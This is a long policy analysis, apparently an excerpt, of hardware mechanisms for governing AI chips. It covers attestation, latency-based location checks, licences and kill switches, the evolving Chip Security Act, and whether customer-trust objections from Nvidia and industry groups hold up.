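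Chips already provide attestation, which is evidence that nobody has altered them, for commercial reasons. A hospital that rents computing power may want this evidence before it sends patient records to the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that Nvidia markets attestation for confidential computing and that the big cloud companies use it.

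An ordinary attestation report identifies a chip's firmware but not the computation the chip is running, so a chip training a forbidden model and a chip forecasting the weather could send identical reports. The vendor also decides which firmware to approve, so a verifier who accepts a report is trusting the vendor. If a government made the vendor sign and approve altered firmware, a chip running that firmware would still pass attestation.

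The main risk to the owner is that a vendor could use attestation to reject chips running firmware it no longer approves, including an old version the owner has kept because the new one removes a capability.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Attestation shows which chip is answering, but not where it is. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) divides methods of locating a chip into three groups. A device can report its own position, as a phone does using satellite signals. An observer can also infer the position from the network the device connects through, or time the device's replies.

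An operator can fake a satellite reading or disguise a network connection fairly easily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites this weakness as an objection to the bill. Timing is harder to fake, because the operator would need a signal that travels faster than light.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains location verification using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. The chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long the reply took.

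Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The measured time includes the journey in both directions, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × (reply time ÷ 2)

A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 5 = 1,000 km of the server. The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the routers and the chip itself each add a little delay. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the server can easily deal with a noisy connection by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply.

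Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip is in nearby Malaysia. A reply might take 2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 200 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel through air faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond, but even a straight radio link would take more than 17 milliseconds. The 2-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, but it can't show which of two neighbouring Malaysian data centres holds the chip.

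Verifying a chip's location by response time is harder near borders. A chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds could be in Guangzhou, about 800 km away. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within the distance that each reply time allows.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). One server could confirm that a chip is within that distance only if the whole exchange took no more than 0.8 milliseconds, which would require a nearby server and a chip that signs almost instantly. This accuracy may be realistic around a large cluster of data centres, but it is optimistic worldwide. Export enforcement can usually work with less accuracy, because it mostly needs to know which country a chip is in.

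Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, although the chipmakers' trade association has called the bill's tracking requirements untested.

### Relays, stolen keys and silence

A smuggler might leave a computer at the approved address in Malaysia to receive the challenges. That computer could not sign replies itself, because the key is inside the chip. It would have to forward each challenge to the chip in China and wait for the signature, which would add the delay that the server checks for.

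Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could defeat the check by copying the key to a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge quickly and correctly while the chip worked in China. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would need 1,000 keys, and the danger depends on how much it costs to extract each one. An attacker who took over the landmark server could also make it report false times.

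The simplest evasion is not to answer. A smuggled chip with no outside connection won't respond, but nor will one that is broken, in storage or in a secure data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. A missing response therefore gives an investigator little more than a reason to ask questions.

Even a prompt, genuine reply to a location check can mislead, because Chinese AI companies also use advanced chips remotely, in data centres outside China. Those chips would pass every check. Congress is trying to address this through a separate measure, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

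### Stopping a chip

Disabling a chip by command resembles updating its software. Someone with the right key signs an instruction for a particular chip. The chip checks the signature, then stops or slows down. But the instruction has to reach the chip, and an operator can prevent that by cutting the connection, as a careful smuggler would do from the start.

A renewable licence avoids this problem because the chip stops by default, so the issuer can disable it simply by not renewing the licence. Each licence is signed by the issuer, names the chip, and sets how long it may run or how much computing it may do. The chip counts down this allowance, and the operator has to install a new licence before it runs out, either over the internet or by carrying a file into the building.

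The length of the licence determines how quickly a diverted chip stops working. If licences last 90 days and smugglers divert chips at random points in that period, a diverted chip will run for another 45 days on average. One-day licences would reduce this to 12 hours, but honest customers' chips could then shut down within a day if the issuer had a fault or went bankrupt, or if its government fell out with the customer's.

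A licence issuer that mistakes a smuggler for an honest customer will keep renewing the smuggler's licence, so it needs something like a location check to decide whom to refuse. Geofencing both checks a chip's location and disables the chip outside an approved area, whereas a location check alone would leave it running.

Vendors already sell products with licences of this sort. Nvidia's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines slows down if it cannot obtain a licence. But that licence is meant to collect fees from customers who mostly intend to pay, so it provides little evidence about whether a licence could withstand a government trying to break it.

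### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act mainly concerns the location of chips. Its supporters want to stop smugglers from getting American AI chips into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. The number is very uncertain, since the think-tank report behind it gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. But few people dispute that smuggling happens, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged it to senators in December 2026.

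Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed within days and had the same central requirement. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

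The original Senate text also gave the department a year to study further mechanisms. The study had to cover ways to check a chip's workload and ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which plainly includes disabling them. If the department judged any further mechanism appropriate, it would have to require it within two more years. A chipmaker in 2025 could reasonably read this as a possible route to a kill switch.

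Lawmakers then gave companies more ways to comply. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives already listed alternatives to location pings, and on 26 March 2026 the House committee responsible for export controls approved a longer version. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents it as a way to keep exported chips out of the Chinese military's hands. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, redrafted the bill in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill. His text allows:

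- periodic audits or inventories at the site the government approved for the chips;
- periodic attestations that no chips are missing, by a US-based company, its subsidiary or another company the department considers reliable;
- location pings to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that the department decides can show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a barred destination.

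"Attestation" in this list means a legal statement by the company about its chips, not a cryptographic signature produced by the chips. To use this option, an American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The option suits a large cloud company running its own data centres abroad, and it would also work for sites with no internet connection.

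A vendor might therefore meet the requirement without adding any function to its chips. But the department chooses the method, and it could set different methods for different regions and companies.

Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though the department could still require surprise visits in its rules.

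### Longer deadlines

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the bill became slower as well as more flexible.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a barred destination |
| Deadline for that requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rules on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year |
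| Study of further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Action after the study | The department must require those it finds appropriate, within two years | The department may require them, within two years |

If the March version became law in December 2026, exporters might not face the basic requirement until December 2027. Any stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, and the department could decide against them. Both dates are the latest permitted, so the department could move faster. Rehman suspects that industry lobbying lengthened the timetable.

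The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version of the bill would require ten more government employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people cannot monitor every advanced chip the country exports, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

The office did not count the chip security requirements as a new mandate on exporters who need a licence, because the law does not presume they will get one.

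It is less clear how much the government would learn about ordinary customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But under both the 2025 text of the bill and Huizenga's, the department may record the location and current user of every covered chip it chooses to track, and may require companies to supply that information. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, and foreign buyers would be wise to assume that it will exist.

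### The clause on kill switches

The May 2025 text did not mention kill switches. Huizenga's June 2026 text includes a clause that bars reading the measure as directing the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity and to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The measure would not apply to chips inside the United States.

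Huizenga's version also drops references to workload checks and modifying illegally acquired chips from the study requirement, although the department could still examine any other method it thought appropriate.

The 2026 text does not mandate kill switches, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill's effect when it describes it as explicitly forbidding them. The clause prevents the act from being read as obliging the department to require a kill switch. It does not forbid the department to require one under a different power, and the same list of clauses leaves its other export-control powers in place. A kill switch imposed as a condition of an export licence would therefore raise a separate legal question.

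Huizenga also included a provision that would let the department waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with rival foreign chips that the department's other powers could not solve. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

### The annual defence bill

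The National Defense Authorization Act sets US military policy each year. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, which makes it attractive to lawmakers whose measures might not get a vote of their own. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the equipment for making them. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the plan a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

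Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the first sign of his support. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congress was expecting the final text of the defence bill within days, and the wording could still change. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it probably still allows a choice of methods. It looks likely to pass, but Congress dropped a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it.

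### Foster's licences to operate

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than the Act by requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. He intends to introduce a bill to do this in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review. A chip could connect only after its licence was verified.

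Foster has not said who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or whether they would cover chips in the United States, and much depends on these details. "Connect" is also ambiguous. A check made only when a chip joined a network would not stop a chip that was already running, but a licence that needed regular renewal would.

On either reading, a chip could lose some or all of its usefulness because its owner lacked permission. The June version of the Chip Security Act disclaims any such requirement. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the Act's tracking measures, but that is not evidence that Nvidia would accept operating licences or that the licences would be hard to defeat.

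### Verifying an international agreement

Researchers were working on operating licences before Congress became interested in them. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed them in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argued that vendors had already built much of the necessary technology into everyday products such as the iPhone, which blocks the installation of unauthorised apps.

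In the same month, the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), in which Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues looked for features that would justify exempting some chips from export controls. One of their two designs was a licence that an operator could install without an internet connection. The other would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so a buyer could not combine many small orders into a supercomputer.

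An international agreement would require different evidence from export rules. To enforce its own export rules, the United States mainly needs to know whether a chip has reached a barred country or user. But if the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size without safety tests, either side could cheat even with every chip where its owner said it was. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

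They would also need to find out without seeing the other side's models, which both governments would want to keep secret. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested a way to do this for training. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in a form inspectors could check later. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to show how it produced those weights. Governments would track the chip supply so that nobody could assemble a large number of chips outside the system.

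Rehman argues that the Chip Security Act's record of chips and users could one day help verify a treaty. The record would be a useful start, but it would cover only exported chips. China would presumably care most about the chips in American data centres, and the United States would want to count the chips Chinese companies make for themselves.

The two sides would also have to trust the evidence. The US government may accept a report that relies on Nvidia's keys and list of approved firmware. A Chinese inspector would have good reason to reject it, since American officials might have compelled Nvidia to approve other firmware. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a report from Huawei.

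*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules, and outsiders could examine its design. This is far more intrusive than timing a few signed replies. Control over changes to the rules would also be critical, because a government that could change them on its own could use the device against the other side's data centres.

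In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But the researchers found that nobody had yet built most of the necessary technology or tested it against serious attacks.

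Separate monitoring devices could suit a treaty better than functions inside the chip. Each government could help design and inspect them, so neither would have to rely entirely on the other country's chipmaker. The chipmaker might still have to open up parts of its hardware so the devices could connect, but it would not need to hold the key that controlled whether a rival power's data centres could run.

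## Customer trust and sales as reasons to refuse

Apple's remaining objection in 2016 was commercial. It argued that customers would stop trusting its products if it helped the FBI get into a phone. Chipmakers and their trade groups now make the same argument about location checks and kill switches. They rely on it more than Apple did because many of their customers are foreign companies and governments that may already be uneasy about depending on American hardware.

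The trust argument has four premises:

1. Customers can tell that the access exists.
2. They care enough for it to affect what they buy.
3. They have somewhere else to go.
4. The sales a vendor loses by complying are worth more than what it would lose by defying the government.

A vendor that complies with a government demand keeps its sales if customers don't know, don't care or can't leave. Even if customers do leave, the vendor may still be better off complying if the government can punish refusal severely enough.

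### The marketing charge

Prosecutors thought Apple's concern for its customers was really concern for its brand. In its March 2016 reply, the U.S. Department of Justice blamed the burden of complying on Apple's "deliberate marketing decision" to build phones that the government could not search even with a warrant.

Apple answered with a sworn statement from its advertising director, who said that Apple had run about 1,800 advertisements since releasing iOS 8 and that none had promoted the software's ability to keep the police out. That was a fair reply about advertisements, but Apple's privacy page had told customers in 2014 that, "unlike our competitors", it could not bypass their passcodes, which is hard to read as anything but a selling point.

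If prosecutors were right about Apple's motive, that would be a reason to check its factual claims more carefully, but it would not make any of them false. For example, whether Apple could adapt a signed file for a second phone doesn't depend on why Apple raised the point. The trust argument is itself a prediction that sales will fall, so accusing Apple of caring only about sales does not rebut it.

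A vendor's commercial motive matters more when outsiders can't check its claims about lost sales. The vendor knows far more than a judge does about what its customers will tolerate, and it has a strong incentive to predict a large loss. Its prediction deserves about as much weight as any company's estimate of what a new regulation will cost it.

The Justice Department made a better point when it argued that lost trust does not excuse a company from a court order. It noted that Apple's own customer, the county that owned Farook's phone, wanted it unlocked. Two phone companies had earlier made arguments like Apple's and lost. New York Telephone told the Supreme Court that protecting privacy was fundamental to its business, and Mountain Bell warned that it could not keep operating if the public saw it as an extension of law enforcement.

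Both phone companies also stayed in business, but that is little evidence of how Apple would have fared, because each had a near-monopoly on local calls. A household in Phoenix that disliked Mountain Bell's call tracing had to put up with it or give up its telephone, while Apple's customers could buy a Samsung phone instead.

### What phone owners told pollsters

Pollsters asked Americans about the dispute while it was going on, and the answers depended heavily on the question.

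In February 2016, the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 adults whether Apple should unlock the phone. It first told them that the FBI said getting into the phone was an important part of its investigation, and that Apple said unlocking it could compromise other users' security. Fifty-one percent said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent said it should not.

Reuters and Ipsos polled people the same month. They explained in their question that Apple was opposing a court order because it feared having to help in later cases unrelated to national security, and because hackers might benefit. They gave no reason for the FBI's side. Forty-six percent agreed with Apple's decision and 35 percent disagreed.

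Apple was 13 points behind in one poll and 11 points ahead in the other. Many people probably had no firm view and answered based on whichever reasons they had just heard.

Neither question covered whether people would buy a different phone, which the trust argument depends on. Among iPhone owners in Pew's survey, 47 percent favoured unlocking the phone and 43 percent opposed it. On those numbers, helping the FBI would have pleased about as many of Apple's customers as it upset. Some of the 43 percent might have left, but replacing a phone takes much more effort than disapproving of a company in a survey.

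Apple's later concession in China is a rough test of whether such concessions hurt sales. In February 2018 it handed its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a local company. Its sales in Greater China rose 16 percent that financial year, from $44.8 billion to $51.9 billion. They fell by about as much the next year, which Apple blamed mainly on a slowing economy. There is no clear sign of lost trust in those figures. But Chinese customers who disliked the change had no better alternative, because Chinese law applied to every other phone maker too.

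### Forecasts after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described how the agency collected data from large American technology companies. Analysts quickly tried to estimate what the lost trust would cost.

That August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that US cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. It got the lower figure by assuming they would lose about 10 percent of the foreign market to rivals, and the higher figure by assuming 20 percent. The foundation relied partly on an industry survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the US said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. Forrester, a research firm, thought the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016. Its estimate was higher because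 it also counted American customers and other kinds of outsourced computing.

Forrester cut its estimate to $47 billion in 2015. The think tank revised its estimate upward, saying the damage would probably far exceed $35 billion, but it did not give a new total.

Meanwhile, the American companies grew quickly. Annual revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. Synergy Research, which tracks the industry, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Any distrust European customers felt did not stop most of them from buying from American companies.

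The disclosures may still have cost American companies sales, since nobody can observe how fast Amazon would have grown without them. The companies also responded by adding encryption and opening data centres in Europe, which cost money and may have kept customers who would otherwise have left. But forecasters who multiplied the size of a market by the share of people who said they were worried seem to have overestimated how many would act on that worry.

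Some companies did lose sales. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, partly over surveillance, and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. Reuters reported in 2015 that China's central government had dropped all Cisco products from its approved purchasing list, which had included 60 in 2012. Both buyers were governments that could turn to a domestic supplier. China also had the motive of helping its own technology companies grow.

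### Nvidia's blog post

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, set out its objections to built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on 5 August 2025. The statement played roughly the same role in the chip debate as Cook's letter had in the phone debate. It makes several claims, some much better than others.

Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown this to be false. But the denial covers only the chips as they are now. A company that signs its chips' firmware could later sign a version that behaves differently, so the denial doesn't rule out changes a government might make Nvidia carry out.

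Nvidia said kill switches would be "a gift to hackers", which repeats Apple's argument about creating a target for attackers. Nvidia added that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would create a single point of failure.

Nvidia was wrong to write that the principle of fixing weaknesses, not creating them, was "universally held and beyond question" until recently. US law has required phone companies to build in wiretapping since 1994, and the Clipper chip, which Nvidia's post later discusses, was a government proposal to build in access.

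**Clipper's built-in access undermined users' confidence.** This is the post's best evidence about trust, although the flaw Blaze found in Clipper helped users evade the police rather than exposing them to attackers. Private customers could buy encryption without government access, and few wanted Clipper phones.

Nvidia warned that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", but it offered no estimate of lost sales and named no customer who had threatened to leave. It listed uses for its chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic systems and game consoles, which suggests how many kinds of customer might worry. However, the list overstates the reach of the proposal in Congress, the draft Chip Security Act, which excluded consumer hardware according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS did share the broader concern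 that a badly designed mandate could erode trust in American chips.

People who favour kill switches often point out that phone owners can already find or erase a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replied that those features are optional software the owner controls, whereas a kill switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

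The comparison with the car dealer is persuasive about who should hold the control, but Nvidia's distinction combines three separate questions: whether the function is in hardware or software, whether the customer can decline it, and who can use it. For example, a licence check could run entirely in software and still let somebody else stop the chip, while a location check could use keys in the hardware without being able to stop anything. Of the three, whether the function is in hardware probably matters least to a customer's trust.

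Nvidia's post never mentions location verification, which was the Chip Security Act's central requirement at the time. Nvidia chose instead to argue against the most alarming requirement Congress might eventually want.

### China's summons over the H20

Nvidia also had a more urgent reason to deny that its chips had kill switches. On 31 July 2025, five days before the post, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits. CTV News reported that the Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales to China only about two weeks earlier. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

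The regulator published no technical evidence. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* shows that it relied on American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and on a claim, which it attributed to American AI experts, that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It may have been thinking of people such as Illinois congressman Bill Foster, who told Reuters in May that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products.

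China accused Nvidia of building a kill switch into its chips, even though Nvidia had refused to do so. The argument that refusing protects customer trust depends on customers being able to tell whether such access exists. Chinese buyers could not easily confirm that the chips had no kill switch, and a bill in Congress was enough to make the suspicion plausible.

It is hard to say how much the summons cost Nvidia. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on 27 July, but the quarter ended before the summons, and the US block explains most of the lack of sales. In late August, Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers now had licences, but that it had not shipped any H20s under them. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had left H20 sales to China out of its forecast because of "geopolitical issues", and that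 these sales could bring in up to $5 billion in the next quarter if those issues eased. The sales came to about $50 million, or 1 percent of the $5 billion.

Lost trust was only one possible cause. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had also taken offence at the US commerce secretary's boast that America was not selling China its best technology. The US government had asked for 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

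Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that they were less worried than their government. Buyers in China were paying for smuggled Nvidia chips that their regulator had described as a security risk. They may have believed Nvidia's denial, though, and might feel differently about a chip that really did report its location.

The loss did Nvidia little visible harm. Its total revenue that quarter was a record $57 billion, because demand elsewhere far exceeded what China would have bought.

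### Who could buy elsewhere

Apple sold about 231 million iPhones in its 2015 financial year. Most buyers could have switched to Android for their next phone, with some inconvenience. They knew about the FBI dispute only from the news, and few could have checked what Apple's software did.

Nvidia has far fewer customers than Apple, and some of them are very large. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue, though these may have been companies that build servers for others. A year later, data centres provided $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in quarterly revenue, according to *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers* (Estrada, 2026). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The other customers include smaller cloud companies, AI developers and governments.

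Foreign governments and the companies that serve them are probably the customers most likely to care about American control, but Nvidia's accounts don't show clearly how much they buy. For instance, Nvidia invoiced $10.1 billion of sales in Singapore in the quarter to July 2025, but Fortune reported that 99 percent of the restricted data-centre revenue billed there came from customers based in the United States.

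Large buyers are better able than phone owners to find out what a chip does. They employ security engineers and can negotiate contract terms on who may see their data. They also care more about a shutdown, since a company that rents out computing power would lose its income if its chips stopped working.

But they have fewer alternatives. AMD, Intel and Google also make AI chips, but all three are American, so the Chip Security Act would apply to their exports too. A customer that switched would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Huawei is the obvious supplier outside American control, but in June 2025 a US official estimated that it would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. It may be making many more now, although Chinese demand has grown too.

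In the short run, Nvidia's position therefore looks more like Mountain Bell's than Apple's. Outside China, a customer that dislikes an American requirement will probably complain and buy the chips anyway. The trust argument is stronger over ten years, because governments that feel dependent on a foreign supplier can pay for an alternative, as China is doing, and buyers who have moved to Huawei's chips and software may not come back.

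### Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, when reporters asked about Foster's earlier proposal to track chips, Nvidia said it could not track its products after selling them, according to ActuIA's *Foster Bill*. By December, it had built software that could track them, at least roughly.

Nvidia confirmed that it had built location verification software after Reuters reported it. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the Reuters story as carried by The Star, reports a company official's explanation that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. This could show which country the chip was in. The data would travel only from the customer to Nvidia, and the company repeated that there was "no kill switch". Some software experts thought Nvidia could add location checks without making its chips less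 secure.

Nvidia's own announcement presented the tool mainly as a way to keep data centres running well by helping operators spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. Nvidia described it as opt-in software that the customer installs, with open-source code that outsiders could examine. This description closely fitted the distinction in the August post.

It also made the tool nearly useless against smuggling, because a smuggler would not install it. TechSpot made a similar criticism at the time.

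Nvidia later named the tool Fleet Intelligence and made it generally available for free in May 2026. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which can also check chips by remote attestation once a day or on request. According to Nvidia, attestation works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on its older Hopper chips, which include the H100. With Hopper chips, Nvidia therefore has less assurance that it is communicating with the right chip.

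Nvidia's monitoring tool weakens the argument that location checks would damage customers' trust. Cloud companies such as Lambda tried the tool before its release and praised it, so at least some customers will let Nvidia monitor their chips if they get something useful in return. But these companies chose to install it and had reason to think the information it collected was for their own benefit.

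### The trade groups' objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

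Three months earlier, Nvidia had confirmed that it had already built location verification. The contradiction is only partial, because the association was objecting to a mandate for mechanisms on the chip, while Nvidia's tool was optional software. Location verification might also be harder for other members to build. Still, the statement gave no indication that the association's best-known member had demonstrated such a tool to customers.

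In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, explained how the loss of trust might happen. He said allied countries already have doubts about American technology, and some are replacing American software. A tracking mandate would make it look as if Washington was tightening its control. Chinese companies would then advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and American allies would have to choose between better performance and what they might see as greater privacy.

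Flynn called the allies' existing concerns unfounded and accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location. His argument is therefore about appearances. It could still be right, because China's treatment of the H20 shows that an unproven suspicion can hurt sales. But the industry adds to such suspicion when it describes location checks and kill switches as the same thing. Flynn's preferred alternative was more money and staff for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

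Six other companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that the Act would instead increase sales, speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They reasoned that verification would make chipmakers and their customers more confident that they were obeying the export rules. The six companies were in the business of tracking shipments, so they stood to gain from the bill, just as chipmakers stood to save money without it. Neither side published figures for comparing the sales lost to distrust with the sales gained from greater confidence.

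### What Nvidia told Foster

Foster gave his account of Nvidia's private position in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he said the company's representatives "never put anything in writing", but when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

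Foster cosponsored the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. His account is still believable, because Nvidia had said publicly that it could estimate which country a chip was in. If he is right, the industry association's warning that the mechanisms might be infeasible did not reflect what its largest member thought about its own chips.

This doesn't refute the trust argument, since a location check that is easy to build can still drive customers away. But Nvidia had let its trade association make both objections in the same statement. When one turns out to be weak, lawmakers have good reason to ask for evidence for the other. Newsroom America reports that Foster had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such measures voluntarily.

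### From an option to a condition

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and are usually much smaller than the hyperscalers. Nvidia said the tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Dylan Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the new compliance measures matter particularly to Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

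The tool still cannot disable anything, so Nvidia has kept its promise about kill switches. But it no longer holds that monitoring should be the customer's choice, at least for these customers. The data is also no longer just for the customer's benefit, since the stated purpose is to satisfy American auditors.

Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small fraction of what it sells. If each chip and the equipment around it brought in $50,000, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter of 2026 would equal sales of almost 1.8 million chips.

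The new requirement is the best available evidence of how much Nvidia fears losing customers over location checks. A company that expected neoclouds to leave in large numbers would be unlikely to impose the checks before Congress required them. Nvidia may still expect to lose some customers but prefer that to a stricter law, which it may have acted to head off. Either way, it judged the loss acceptable. It is not yet clear how neoclouds will respond.

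### Huang's testimony

Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. A year earlier, the company had declined to say whether the software could do that. Huang said no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government. He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, though this does not show how hard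 Nvidia had looked for diversion.

Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked about a different kind of trust, namely whether American companies can be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

When Apple defied the Justice Department in February 2016, it could still sell iPhones the next day, and it got a good deal of favourable publicity. Nvidia needs the US government's permission for some of its foreign sales, and Congress can extend that requirement to others. If Nvidia refuses to help find smuggled chips, the government may stop trusting it and block sales to whole countries, whatever customers there think of the company.

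## Whether other governments would demand the same control over chips

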